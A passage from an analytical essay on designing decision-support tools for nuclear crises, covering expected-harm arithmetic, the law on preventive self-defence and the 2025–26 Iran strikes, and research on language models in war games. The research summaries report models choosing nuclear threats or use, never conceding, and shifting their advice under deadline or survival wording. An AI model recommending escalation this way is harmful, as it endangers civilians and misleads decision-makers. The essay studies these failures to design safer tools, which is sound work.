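That benefit is large if State A can still strike later. If it waits four hours for the second warning system and strikes only after another alarm, with r at 5% and e still at 0.6, expected deaths are about 33,000, compared with 538,000 if it strikes now. If the danger is spread evenly over the 72 hours, the chance of the attack arriving during those four hours adds only about 1,300 expected deaths.

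A second alarm would raise the chance of attack to about 17%, and at that point the calculation does favour force. Waiting would lead to about 1.7 million expected deaths and striking to about 1.2 million. The head of government should see this result, but it depends on very uncertain inputs. In about five out of six such cases, no attack would be coming. If r were 10% instead of 5%, the advantage of striking would disappear. If the base rate were 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the chance of attack after two alarms would be only 2%, far below the threshold. Other measures, such as calling State B again or moving people out of the likely targets, might still do better than either choice.

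### What to show when officials disagree

Officials may disagree about facts, such as the value of r, or about principles, such as whether to count very small chances at all. A single recommendation hides both kinds of disagreement. A more useful figure is the highest value of r at which the strike would still do less expected harm than waiting, which is ep − D/H. For State A:

0.6 × 0.45% − 0.2% = 0.07%, or about 1 in 1,400.

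Everyone can then argue about whether the chance that this strike starts a nuclear war is below 1 in 1,400. With the pessimistic base rate, the limit rises to about 2.4%. With the optimistic one, no value of r is low enough, because the strike would certainly kill more people than it could be expected to save.

The tool can also show how the choice changes with the principle. The table compares waiting, calling and striking, using State A's 0.45%.

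| Principle | Preferred option if r is 5% | Preferred option if r is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest expected deaths | Call | Call |
| Ignore chances below 1 in 2 quadrillion | Call | Call |
| Ignore each separate chance below 0.2% | Call | Strike |
| Make the worst outcome as mild as possible | Wait or call | Wait or call |

Only one entry favours the strike, and the tool should show that this is because the rule removed both ways a strike could end in nuclear war. The last row ranks waiting and calling equally because their worst outcome is the same attack. Striking ranks lower there because it adds 20,000 deaths to a war that might happen anyway.

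The tool should not average these principles or pick one without telling its users. If officials have not agreed how to weigh deaths in State B against deaths in State A, the tool should tell users this and make no recommendation on force where the weighting would change the answer. Here the weighting would not change the case for the call. A dispute over r is different because better intelligence about State B's orders and crews might narrow it, and staff can tell the head of government how long that intelligence would take to get.

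## Show what the law on the use of force requires

After a second alarm, State A's calculation favoured a strike, but that would not make it lawful. A state that uses force first needs either permission from the UN Security Council or a valid claim of self-defence, and a lower expected death toll provides neither. State A's lawyers therefore need facts that the calculation leaves out, such as whether State B has decided to attack. Once a war has begun, a separate set of rules covers every attack in it.

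### Conditions for using force first

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the threat or use of force against another state. Article 51 preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". State B has not attacked, so State A can rely on Article 51 only if the right applies before State B strikes.

Many governments hold that it does, and they trace the rule to the sinking of a steamboat, the *Caroline*. Jeremy Wright, then the British government's chief legal adviser, recounted the incident in *Attorney General's speech at the International Institute for Strategic Studies* (2017). In December 1837 a militia party under British naval command crossed from Canada into the United States and seized the boat, which the commander believed had carried weapons to Canadian rebels. The party set it on fire and sent it over Niagara Falls, killing two people. In the letters that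 followed, US Secretary of State Daniel Webster accepted such action only when the need was "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

Lawyers now apply three conditions, and each depends on a different probability:

- *Imminence* means that an armed attack is about to happen. It depends on how likely the attack is and how soon it would come.
- *Necessity* means that only force can stop the attack. It depends on the chance that something else, such as a hotline call, would work.
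- *Proportionality* limits the defender to the force needed to stop the attack. It depends on the chance that a smaller strike would be enough.

The Charter sets no percentage for any of these. In a 2003 case about US attacks on Iranian oil platforms, the International Court of Justice called the requirement of necessity "strict and objective" and left no room for government discretion. Lawyers disagree about how far an honest and reasonable mistake can excuse a government. If State A attacked after two alarms, it would be wrong about five times in six. If State B were only holding an exercise, State A would have started the war, even if it had calculated the probability carefully.

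### What counts as imminent

The legal scholar Marko Milanovic, cited by Middle East Eye, distinguishes three positions on when a state may use force in self-defence: only after an attack has occurred, also against an imminent attack, or even against a threat that may arise later. He writes that most international lawyers consider the last position, preventive self-defence, untenable. Since 2001, the argument has mostly been about how broadly governments can interpret the word "imminent".

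The US National Security Strategy of 2002 stretched the concept of an imminent threat furthest. It held that terrorists or hostile states could use weapons of mass destruction without warning, and that a greater threat made a stronger case for acting early, even if nobody knew when or where the attack would come. This reasoning resembles an expected-harm calculation that leaves out the risks of using force, because it lets the size of a catastrophe make up for weak evidence that one is coming.

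In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to Britain's Foreign Office, proposed factors for judging whether an attack is imminent. They include the nature and immediacy of the threat, the probability of an attack, whether it is part of a continuing pattern, its likely scale, and the likelihood of a later chance to stop it with less harm. Wright adopted these factors for the British government in 2017. He was speaking about armed groups such as Islamic State, and he rejected the use of force to stop a threat from arising. Just Security's *The United Kingdom's "Modern Law of Self-Defence"* criticised him for not separating two very different meanings of imminence.

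Bethlehem's list doesn't assign weights to its factors, so an official could multiply the probability of an attack by its scale and call the attack "imminent" if the result is large. State A's 45,000 expected deaths would then become a legal argument. Wright's speech doesn't support that reading, because he wanted clear evidence that someone was planning and directing an attack.

Michael Schmitt, a leading scholar of military law, defends a "last window of opportunity" test in the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025). Under this test, a state may strike well before an attack if the enemy intends to attack and has the capability, and if the state will soon lose its chance to defend itself effectively. The test relaxes the requirement about timing but still requires near certainty. In Schmitt's original 2003 wording, the attack must be "almost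 certainly going to occur" and the attacker irrevocably committed, a standard that State A's 17% falls far short of.

Schmitt later loosened the test for nuclear threats. He argued that a state facing destruction deserves more leeway, that a side that makes threats should bear the risk that others wrongly take them seriously, and that being likely to acquire a weapon soon could count as capability. Opinio Juris' *The "Last Window of Opportunity" Test Is Not the Law* (2025) objects that the test then has no clear limits. For example, it is unclear whether "likely" means more likely than not or requires clear and convincing evidence, and whether a more destructive weapon would justify less certainty.

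Opinio Juris also reports that at most four governments have claimed a right to strike on the last-window theory: the United States, Britain, Australia and Israel. The 120 members of the Non-Aligned Movement declared in 2019 that Article 51 is restrictive and that nobody should reinterpret it. They did not name the last-window test, but they rejected even narrower claims. Customary law depends on what states do and accept as law, so this is strong evidence that the wider reading remains a minority position.

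### The strikes on Iran

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, missiles and commanders on 13 June 2025. Four days later it told the Security Council that Iran's weapons programmes posed an "existential and imminent threat", according to Just Security. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June. In a letter, the US Mission to the United Nations (2025) said the strikes were meant to defend Israel and American interests after peaceful measures had run out.

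Published assessments of Iran's intent were more reassuring than those of its capability. In March 2025 the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, reported that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader had not authorised one. But Iran's stock of enriched uranium was at a record level. According to the Arms Control Association's *Did Iran's Nuclear and Missile Programs Pose an Imminent Threat?* (2026), Iran could then have made enough weapons-grade uranium for several bombs within a week, and probably warheads within six months. The day before Israel struck, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, found Iran in breach of its inspection duties.

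Schmitt thought lawyers could make a credible case either way. Israel's main difficulty was that American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet two days later. It also faced a precedent from 1981, when the Security Council unanimously condemned its bombing of an Iraqi reactor and the United States said that the capacity to destroy another state was not enough to justify force.

The June strikes severely damaged Iran's enrichment plants, so by February 2026 Iran would have needed longer to build a bomb. Yet when the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, President Donald Trump said in an address published by CTV News that the aim was "eliminating imminent threats". According to Time (2026), he told congressional leaders days later that Iran would have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said Iran had not been days or weeks from a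 bomb, but he could not rule out everything because his inspectors had lost access to key sites.

Gabbard's written testimony in March stated that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability. SpaceWar reported that she left this out when she spoke to senators and blamed a lack of time. She did tell them that Iran still intended to rebuild, according to Al-Monitor (2026). When Senator Jon Ossoff asked whether the agencies had judged the nuclear threat imminent, she answered that only the president could determine that, as Zeale reported. Intelligence analysts do not make legal findings, so she was partly right, but a finding of imminence depends on facts that analysts supply, and international law does not make one side's president the final judge of it.

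Secretary of State Marco Rubio used "imminent" for a different event, saying that Israel was about to attack Iran and that Iran would then hit American forces. Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* (2026) points out that this argument depends on two uncertain events. If Israel had an 80% chance of attacking and Iran an 80% chance of responding against US bases, the chance of such an Iranian attack would be only 64%. More importantly, the United States had spent months planning the attack with Israel. It could have removed the threat by not taking part and pressing Israel to hold back, so striking Iran was not necessary.

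Rubio also said that in about a year to eighteen months, Iran would have so many missiles and drones that nobody could act against it. *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) treats this as the last chance to act and adds that Iran's air defences were unusually weak. This may well be right militarily, but it is weaker as a legal argument because a year left time to negotiate. Oman's foreign minister had said the day before the attack that a deal was within reach, and technical talks were due the following week.

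The official defence then moved away from imminence. The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026) said that imminence had to be judged in light of decades of Iranian hostility. In April, the US State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026) expressly did not rely on imminence. The department's legal adviser argued that the United States, Israel and Iran had been in one continuous armed conflict since at least June 2025, so nobody needed to show that a new attack was coming.

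If that is correct, the legality of resuming the fighting no longer depends on how likely the next attack is. Critics gave several reasons to doubt the premise. Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"* (2026) notes that Trump had announced an "Official END" to the June war, and that the memorandum identified no Iranian attack on either country since. It adds that Russia was already fighting Ukraine before February 2022, and nobody thinks this made the full invasion lawful. Schmitt, who is more sympathetic to Israel's position, also concluded in 2025 that a state should reassess necessity when the fighting changes character after a lull.

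Most international lawyers who spoke publicly judged the 2026 attack unlawful. The Institute of International Law (2026), an association of scholars, repeated its 2007 finding that preventive self-defence has no legal basis without "an actual or manifestly imminent armed attack". Just Security's *Over 100 International Law Experts Warn* (2026), signed by US-based experts, found no evidence of an imminent threat. One signatory, Harold Koh, had defended an unusually broad American right of self-defence as State Department legal adviser in 2012. By contrast, the retired Canadian military lawyer Ken Watkin and the American professors Geoffrey Corn and Orde Kittrie accept the continuing-conflict argument. Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen suggested that the law must change. Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (2026) replied that the attack was a clear violation.

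### Rules for each attack

A state acting in lawful self-defence can still commit war crimes, because it must follow the same rules in fighting as its attacker. Commanders may aim only at fighters and military objects, a rule called *distinction*. They must take all feasible *precautions* to spare civilians, including checking what the target is. They may not attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Lawyers call this last rule proportionality too, although it doesn't concern how much force a state needs to repel an attack.

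A score for a whole list cannot satisfy the rule of distinction. Even if 90% of the entries are correct, the commander still has to verify the particular building or person. Under the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, anyone whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. In their letter, the experts apply these rules to the school in Minab, which apparently stayed on a target list because of old records. They think the strike probably broke the law and could be a war crime if those responsible were reckless.

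Probability also enters the law through the word "expected". If there is a 10% chance that 300 civilians are sheltering in the basement of a command post, the expected toll of a strike is 30 deaths, but the true toll will be either none or 300. A commander who sees only "30" may approve the strike, but is more likely to order another look if shown both possibilities. The rule on precautions may require that second look anyway. A tool should therefore show the possible outcomes as well as the average.

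State A needs to divide the 20,000 certain deaths into civilians and soldiers, because the rule on excessive harm protects only civilians. The experts include foreseeable indirect harm, such as deaths after a strike cuts off electricity or water. It is less clear whether lawyers should also count the people State B would kill in retaliation. The expected-harm comparison includes them through the 5% risk of nuclear war, so a lawyer who excluded them could accept a strike that looks disastrous to the head of government.

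### The ethics of preventive war

A law can be out of date, so it matters whether the ban on preventive war also makes moral sense. The philosopher David Luban defended most of the ban in *Preventive War* (2004). He is concerned that every government could act on a rule permitting such wars. If State A may attack because State B could become dangerous, State B may attack State A for the same reason, which feeds the reciprocal fear that Schelling described. Luban allows a narrow exception for states with a violent ideology, a record of aggression and a growing capacity to attack. For such a state, he thinks a high probability of attack can partly replace the usual requirement that the attack be close in time. In 2026 he signed the letter condemning the attack on Iran.

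Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane are more willing to permit preventive force, but they don't trust a government to judge its own case. In *The Preventive Use of Force*, also from 2004, they propose requiring a state to present its evidence to the Security Council beforehand and accept an impartial inquiry afterwards. A government that turned out to be wrong would face penalties. If the Council failed to act, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies.

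Luban's approach depends on identifying the right kind of enemy, which frightened leaders tend to do badly. Buchanan and Keohane's approach guards better against error, but it requires institutions that do not exist and time that State A lacks tonight. It would have suited the case of Iran, where Rubio's own estimate left a year or more. State A can still carry out one part of it without new institutions, by preserving the estimate, the evidence and the dissenting views exactly as the head of government saw them, so that an inquiry can test them later.

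### The duty to judge for oneself

The Red Cross has consistently held that the laws of war bind people, and that a commander cannot hand a legal judgement to software. Wen Zhou, one of its legal advisers, and Anna Rosalie Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights, argued this in *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making* (2024). They accept that decision-support tools can help, for example by gathering information about where civilians are, but say users need enough time, training and understanding of the tool to question its output. Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey warned the same year that the military pursuit of speed makes this harder, because careful precautions take time.

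Nearly all this guidance concerns targets within a war. Toni Erskine and Steven Miller (2024) warned that leaders may also defer to machines when deciding whether to go to war. The reason for judging personally is at least as strong at that stage, because a head of government cannot take back the start of a nuclear war, whereas an officer who doubts one target can leave it off the list.

A tool that labeled a threat "imminent" or a strike "lawful" would encourage the deference these scholars fear. "Imminent" is a legal conclusion, and Rubio and Trump applied it to events as different as a bomb in two weeks and retaliation for an Israeli attack. The tool should report the facts that the conclusion depends on, and a named lawyer should write the conclusion.

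### Five fields for the page

Before the second system reports, State A's staff could fill in the legal facts like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evidence of intent | None that distinguishes an attack from an exercise or a precaution. We have not seen the crews' orders. |
| Evidence of capability | State B has nuclear missiles, and its launchers left their garrisons tonight. We do not know whether the crews are ready to fire. |
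| Last time at which waiting stays possible | About 08:00, when planners expect the launchers to have scattered. The second system reports by 06:00. |
| Alternatives to force | Hotline call: not tried. Moving people out of likely targets: not tried. |
| Expected civilian harm | Up to 20,000 deaths from the strike itself, with the civilian share not yet estimated. Separately, a 5% chance of a nuclear war that could kill 10 million people. |

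Intent and capability need separate rows because strong evidence of one can hide the absence of the other. In 2025, Iran had a great deal of enriched uranium but, according to American intelligence, had not decided to build a bomb. A combined "threat level" would have hidden that difference.

The entry for waiting should explain what happens at the deadline. At 08:00 a strike on the launchers would become harder. That does not mean State B would be ready to fire, or that State A would have lost every means of defending itself, which is the only one of the three that would meet Schmitt's test. For Iran, this row would have shown a date between March and September 2027, based on Rubio's estimate, beside an entry showing talks due within days.

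Staff should mark each alternative to force as tried, refused or not tried, and give reasons if they expect it to fail. State A's lawyer could stop reading at that row tonight. State A cannot yet show that force is necessary because nobody has called State B, and the call would take minutes.

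## Present scenarios and options without steering towards escalation

State A's lawyer stopped reading because nobody had called State B. The tool can cause an omission like that, since officials in a hurry are likely to discuss the options it lists. A list with three kinds of strike and no option to call State B would push them towards force, even if every statement in it were true. A set of vivid scenarios that all ended in nuclear war would have the same effect.

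### A scenario is not a forecast

A scenario describes something that could happen, and a forecast gives the chance that it will. "State B's crews scatter, lose contact with headquarters and fire on old orders" is a scenario. It may be worth studying even if its chance is far below 0.45%, because doing so could lead State A to keep open a communication line it had planned to jam. Scenarios also help keep people from treating a small chance as zero. An exercise that took Hamas's plan seriously might have helped Israel in 2023.

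Detail makes a scenario more useful for planning but less likely to come true. Suppose a story of escalation has five steps, and each has a 60% chance of following from the one before. Every step is more likely than not, yet the chance of the whole story is only

0.6⁵ ≈ 7.8%.

At 30% per step, it is about 0.24%. A reader who finds each step believable can easily take the story for a prediction.

A language model can also write hundreds of scenarios in an hour, while a planning staff might write three in a week. If State A's tool produced 20 scenarios and 14 of them (70%) ended in a nuclear exchange, the calculated chance of attack would still be 0.45%. The 70% depends on what the staff asked for and on the texts the model was trained on.

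### How generated scenarios could feed a crisis

In *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink* (2026), James Johnson of the University of Aberdeen argues that generative AI makes scenarios harder to distinguish from forecasts. Its output is so polished and consistent that leaders may mistake an imagined future for a tested prediction, and then for advice. Johnson calls this "synthetic foresight" and thinks it could make a nuclear crisis more dangerous in three ways.

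Repetition can make unlikely escalation seem normal. If a model keeps simulating a Chinese nuclear response to American ships near Taiwan, planners may start planning for it, even if it is historically implausible. Intelligence officials have tended to avoid predicting rare disasters because such predictions usually turn out wrong, which can hurt their careers. That risk doesn't apply to a model, so it may produce these predictions repeatedly.

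A tool can also misjudge intent by putting a firm label on an ambiguous act. Johnson gives the example of Iran's 2025 retaliation against an American base in Qatar, which Iran calibrated to avoid casualties. Human analysts recognised the restraint, but he suggests that an AI system might have classified the attack simply as aggression. He does not report testing a model on this case.

Finally, simulated crises can help cause real ones. In a story by Johnson set in 2028, an American tool reports an 82% chance of Chinese missile strikes on Guam or Okinawa within 96 hours. US forces raise their alert level and disperse aircraft. A Chinese tool classifies these moves as preparation for an American strike and puts the chance of one at 91%, so China mobilises its missile brigades. The American tool counts the mobilisation as confirmation and raises its estimate to 95%.

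The last step, from 82% to 95%, is where the error lies. Under Bayes' rule, it requires a likelihood ratio of about 4, meaning that China would be about four times more likely to mobilise if it had been planning to strike than if it had not. But China would also mobilise after seeing American bombers disperse, even if it had planned no strike. The true ratio might therefore be close to 1, in which case the estimate should hardly have changed. A tool can avoid this mistake only if its input includes what its own side has just done.

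Johnson's argument rests on theory and invented scenarios, which he wrote partly with ChatGPT to see how such models portray a crisis. The scenarios show that a chain of errors is conceivable, but not how often it would happen. The Taiwan story starts at 82%, so it illustrates false certainty better than the misreading of a small chance. Johnson says the dangers are not inevitable and that well-designed tools could support restraint.

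The international relations scholars Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler argue that AI's unemotional analysis could help leaders understand an adversary and give them more room for restraint. According to Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?*, they want AI to complement human judgement, for example by helping to identify an adversary's possible motives. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* also says the main value of these systems is in helping people think differently about escalation and bargaining.

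Both sides could be right about the same software, depending on what staff ask it. If they ask "How might State B attack tonight?", it will list attacks. Asking "What would State B's leaders be afraid of if they had moved these launchers defensively?" is closer to what Holmes and Wheeler have in mind.

### What models choose from a fixed list

Researchers have tested what models recommend in a crisis, but they have mostly not tested how those recommendations affect officials. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that most of the models they put into war games between invented countries escalated, in rare cases to nuclear use. Another 2024 study, led by Max Lamparth, found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated conflict between the United States and China. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University worked on both studies. Her team suspects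 that the cause is the training data, The Decoder reports, because models learn from a literature that dwells on conflict and escalation.

Those models are long obsolete. Jensen and colleagues tested newer ones for their Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark, published in August 2026. Two international relations scholars wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control or the spread of nuclear weapons. Each escalation scenario had five possible answers: no escalation, a threat of conventional force, conventional force, a threat of nuclear force, and nuclear force. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered every version of every scenario five times, producing about 380,000 answers.

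In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of answers. A program picking at random from the five options would choose one of the two nuclear options 40% of the time and some form of escalation 80% of the time, because only one option is peaceful. The models were far more cautious than that, but the list is still heavily weighted towards force.

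The models often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. These mixed prompts produced 78% of DeepSeek's nuclear answers. Consistency did not guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

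Changing which country the model advised had a larger effect than changing the wording. Averaged across models, the share of nuclear answers was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. A quarter of the answers they examined for China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

To test the effect of wording, the researchers added one sentence saying that the situation endangered the state's survival and another naming a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The share of nuclear answers rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. The two sentences always appeared together, so the test cannot separate their effects.

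Unlike a distorted belief, a changed recommendation is not necessarily a mistake, because a threat to a state's survival can be a legitimate reason to consider stronger measures. The change is a mistake when the added sentence only dramatises facts the model already has.

Jensen and colleagues list several limits. There were no correct or human answers to compare the models' answers with. The prompts were all in English, and the results apply only to the model versions tested, some of which newer models have since replaced. The answer choices left out conditional negotiation, private messages, consulting allies and asking for more information.

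When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers and 28 of 72 answers on the other subjects. The alternatives the models proposed often combined listed options or attached conditions, such as diplomacy with a fallback in reserve. Only one of the 40 alternatives included anything nuclear. For State A, asking for more information is one of the best choices, but the benchmark's list would have merged it with doing nothing.

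### Twenty-one simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to full strategic nuclear war.

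At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and a side threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76%. King's College London's press release *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies the 95% figure to threats, but the full paper also gives it for actual tactical use.

Full nuclear war occurred in three games. Gemini chose it in one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, and the simulation's random accidents turned it into full war. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing.

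GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario, but State A should take the result seriously because its assessment includes an 08:00 deadline. The head of government needs to know that time, but staff should run the prompt with and without it to check whether it changes the model's advice.

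At first sight, nuclear use in 95% of games contradicts the benchmark's figure of less than 2% of answers. Part of the gap comes from counting games instead of answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so each included about 31 choices by the two sides. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, the chance of at least one in a game would be

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%.

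The rules probably explain much of the rest. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the difference in force, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that conceded while its rival escalated would lose territory. Payne suggests that the models' training or their concern for reputation may explain why they never conceded, but the scoring is a simpler explanation. The scoring cannot fully explain the behaviour, because two copies of GPT-5.2 played one game under the same rules for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling.

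Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. If so, the detachment that Holmes and Wheeler value could also be a drawback. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions, and *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) criticizes the alarming headlines that such experiments have produced. The games are best read as evidence that a model's advice can change sharply with a deadline or a scoring rule, and they can't be used to estimate how often a real adviser would recommend nuclear use.

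### The same odds, described as a loss

Payne's earlier study, *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (2025), isolates the effect of wording more cleanly. Payne gave five models, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3, a choice of three responses to a rival state. Negotiating secured half a point of territory for certain, matching the rival's move gave a 50% chance of one point, and escalating gave a 25% chance of two. All three were worth half a point on average. Some prompts described the points as territory to gain and others as territory to save from loss.

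| Scenario | Chose to match when described as a gain | Chose to match when described as a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Border dispute | 32.5% | 74.8% |
| Maritime crisis | 45.4% | 75.0% |
| Trade route dispute | 17.9% | 12.0% |

In the two military disputes, describing the same odds as a loss led the models to choose the gamble much more often. Kahneman and Tversky had found the same effect in people. There was no such increase in the trade dispute. When Payne removed the story and gave GPT-4o and o3 the problem as pure mathematics, both identified the options as equal every time.

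These results are milder than those of the war games. Across more than 700 decisions in English, the models chose to escalate only once. The largest effect came from a sports scenario, not a military one. In the final minutes of a game, models chose the riskiest play in 0.8% of answers when the team was level and in 85.6% when it was behind. The models are old now, and staff would have to rerun the test on whichever model they use. This would be easy because the test needs only two descriptions of the same odds.

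### Who follows the machine's advice

A slanted list of options matters more when people defer to it. Automation bias can lead even knowledgeable users to make obvious errors, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024). The paper examines accidents involving Tesla cars, airliners, and US Army and Navy air defences, and recommends countering the bias through training, design and procedures.

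People differ in how much they defer to AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an identification task in a national security setting. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little more tended to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Deference also depended on how difficult the task was and whether the researchers described the adviser as highly competent.

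The participants were members of the public, so the result only suggests how ministers and generals might respond. If it applies to them too, the officials most at risk are those who have used a chatbot enough to trust it but not enough to have seen it fail. The result is also a reason to leave praise such as "advanced" or "high-performance" out of the heading of a tool's report.

Researchers ran a similar experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with members of the public. Michael Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the study suggests training could reduce automation bias in military personnel, but the cadets' training is probably not typical of today's armed forces.

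However, Horowitz and Kahn cite research showing that people become more cautious about trusting algorithms as a decision becomes more serious. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) describes the same pattern in a recent study of soldiers. Another reader wonders whether the soldiers behaved differently because researchers were watching. In a 2024 war game about Taiwan hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, leaders delayed decisions while they examined the reasoning behind AI recommendations. That delay might be welcome before a strike, but it might be harmful if it holds up a telephone call.

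A leader's personality probably matters too. In *Foxes And Hedgehogs In Human-Machine Nuclear Decision-Making* (2026), Johnson suggests that flexible leaders who think in probabilities will handle the same machine advice very differently from leaders attached to one doctrine. A tool's designers cannot choose which kind of leader will use it, so it has to present the list of options fairly to both.

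### Rules for scenarios and option lists

Every scenario should carry a label such as "Possible, not a forecast. No probability assigned." If staff have estimated a probability, they should print that instead. None of these experiments tested such labels on officials, so the case for this rule rests on Johnson's theory and on the difference between calling something possible and forecasting it. A label may fail if the scenario comes with animated missile tracks, as it does in Johnson's stories, so it is safer to present every scenario in plain text of similar length.

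The number of scenarios that end in a given outcome should never be used to indicate how likely that outcome is. Staff can group scenarios by outcome and show one for each, so that fourteen versions of a nuclear exchange take up one entry. They should also require at least one scenario in which the alarm is false and one in which the crisis ends peacefully. If Schneider's explanation about training data is right, there is a particular reason to ask for these explicitly. Grouping can hide routes to the same disaster that may need different precautions, so planners can keep the full set in an annex.

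Every list of options should include waiting, talking and collecting more information as separate entries. The benchmark shows how a list can leave these out and offer only a bare "no escalation" in their place. But Payne's models had eight concessions available and never chose one, so adding peaceful options to a model's prompt does not ensure that the reader will see them. Ordinary software should add these entries to the list whatever the model recommends. If any of them is unavailable, a named official should have to explain why in writing.

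When a model recommends an option, the reader should see how often it did so across repeated runs on the same evidence. Suppose it recommends a strike in 20% of runs. A single run would miss that recommendation 80% of the time, five runs about a third of the time, and twenty runs about 1% of the time. This frequency measures the model's stability, and the tool should show it as a count, such as "4 of 20 runs", because "20%" next to "strike" looks like a probability of success or of attack. It would be simpler to ask the model only to suggest options and to use the expected-harm calculation to compare them.

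The order of options should change from run to run. The evidence for this is weaker, at least for escalation. Jensen and colleagues found that each of the five positions received between 16.5% and 22.7% of answers, close to the 20% expected if order made no difference. On arms control, though, Llama chose the second of two options 65% of the time. Shuffling takes almost no effort when a model is answering. When officials are reading, two people with different copies may both say "option two" and mean different things, so each option should have a name instead of a number.

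A prompt should mention survival only when the mention is evidence. It should include "State B's leader said tonight that his country's survival is at stake," because this may indicate what State B will do, but it should leave out "Our nation's survival depends on your answer." This rule has the most direct experimental support, although the effect of survival language was significant in only three of eight models and came from two sentences together. The same caution applies to naming a nuclear strike as a possible response and to describing a choice only in terms of what State A stands to lose.

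For State A, the scenario list could be as short as this:

> The following scenarios are possibilities, not forecasts, and their number and order do not indicate how likely they are. State B may be conducting an exercise and return the launchers to their garrisons within three days. It may fear an attack and keep its launchers dispersed until it feels safe. It may attack, firing at least one nuclear missile. Or it may have no plan to attack, but fire after mistaking our precautions for a strike.

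The fourth scenario matters because State A's next action can make it more or less likely, so the option list should include the effect of each choice on State B. These figures come from the earlier expected-harm comparison, which uses a 5% chance that a strike starts a nuclear war.

| Option | Expected deaths | How State B might read it |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the second system, then strike only if it also raises an alarm | About 33,000 | No visible change for four hours |
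| Strike the launchers now | 538,000 | As the start of a war |
| Call State B's leader | 30,000 | As reassurance, or as an ultimatum if badly worded |
| Put bombers on alert | 90,000, before counting any lives the alert might save | As preparation for an attack |
| Take no action for 72 hours | 45,000 | No visible change |

Officials can combine some of these options. For example, State A could call now and still wait for the second system. The list should have a blank row for combinations that neither the staff nor the model included.

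## Put the assessment on one page and test it on its users

State A's staff now have a probability, a comparison of options and a set of legal facts. The head of government will probably see one page of this, and two versions of that page based on the same facts could lead to very different decisions.

### Two pages for the same alarm

A bad page might look like this, with the top line in white capitals on a red banner:

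> NUCLEAR THREAT: CRITICAL
>
> Launchers leaving garrisons. Attack risk up 45 times tonight.
>
> System performance: 90% detection.
>
> Window closes 08:00.
>
> Option: strike launchers. Approve / Reject

Every figure on the page is accurate. The chance of attack did rise 45-fold, but the page omits the chance itself, and a hurried reader will probably mistake "90%" for it. The deadline is the time by which the launchers will have scattered, but it reads like the time of an attack. Because the page gives only one option, rejecting that option looks like doing nothing.

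A better page has eight fields. The dissent and the ages of the sources are invented for this page, and the other figures come from the earlier calculations.

| Field | Entry, issued at 02:00 on 4 June, Greenwich time |
|---|---|
| Event and window | State B launches at least one nuclear-armed missile at our territory or armed forces between 02:00 on 4 June and 02:00 on 7 June. |
| Probability | 0.45%, or about 1 alarm in 220. Range: 0.045% to 4.3%, depending on how often such crises end in attack. Other explanations: an exercise, or State B's fear that we will attack. |
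| What would change it | A second, independent system reports by 06:00. Another alarm (about a 2% chance) would raise the estimate to about 17%. Silence would cut it to about 0.05%. |
| Sources | One satellite system, with images from 01:40 tonight. Nothing independent confirms them yet. Our records of State B's exercises are 14 months old. A language model summarised the reports, and an analyst checked the summary against them. |
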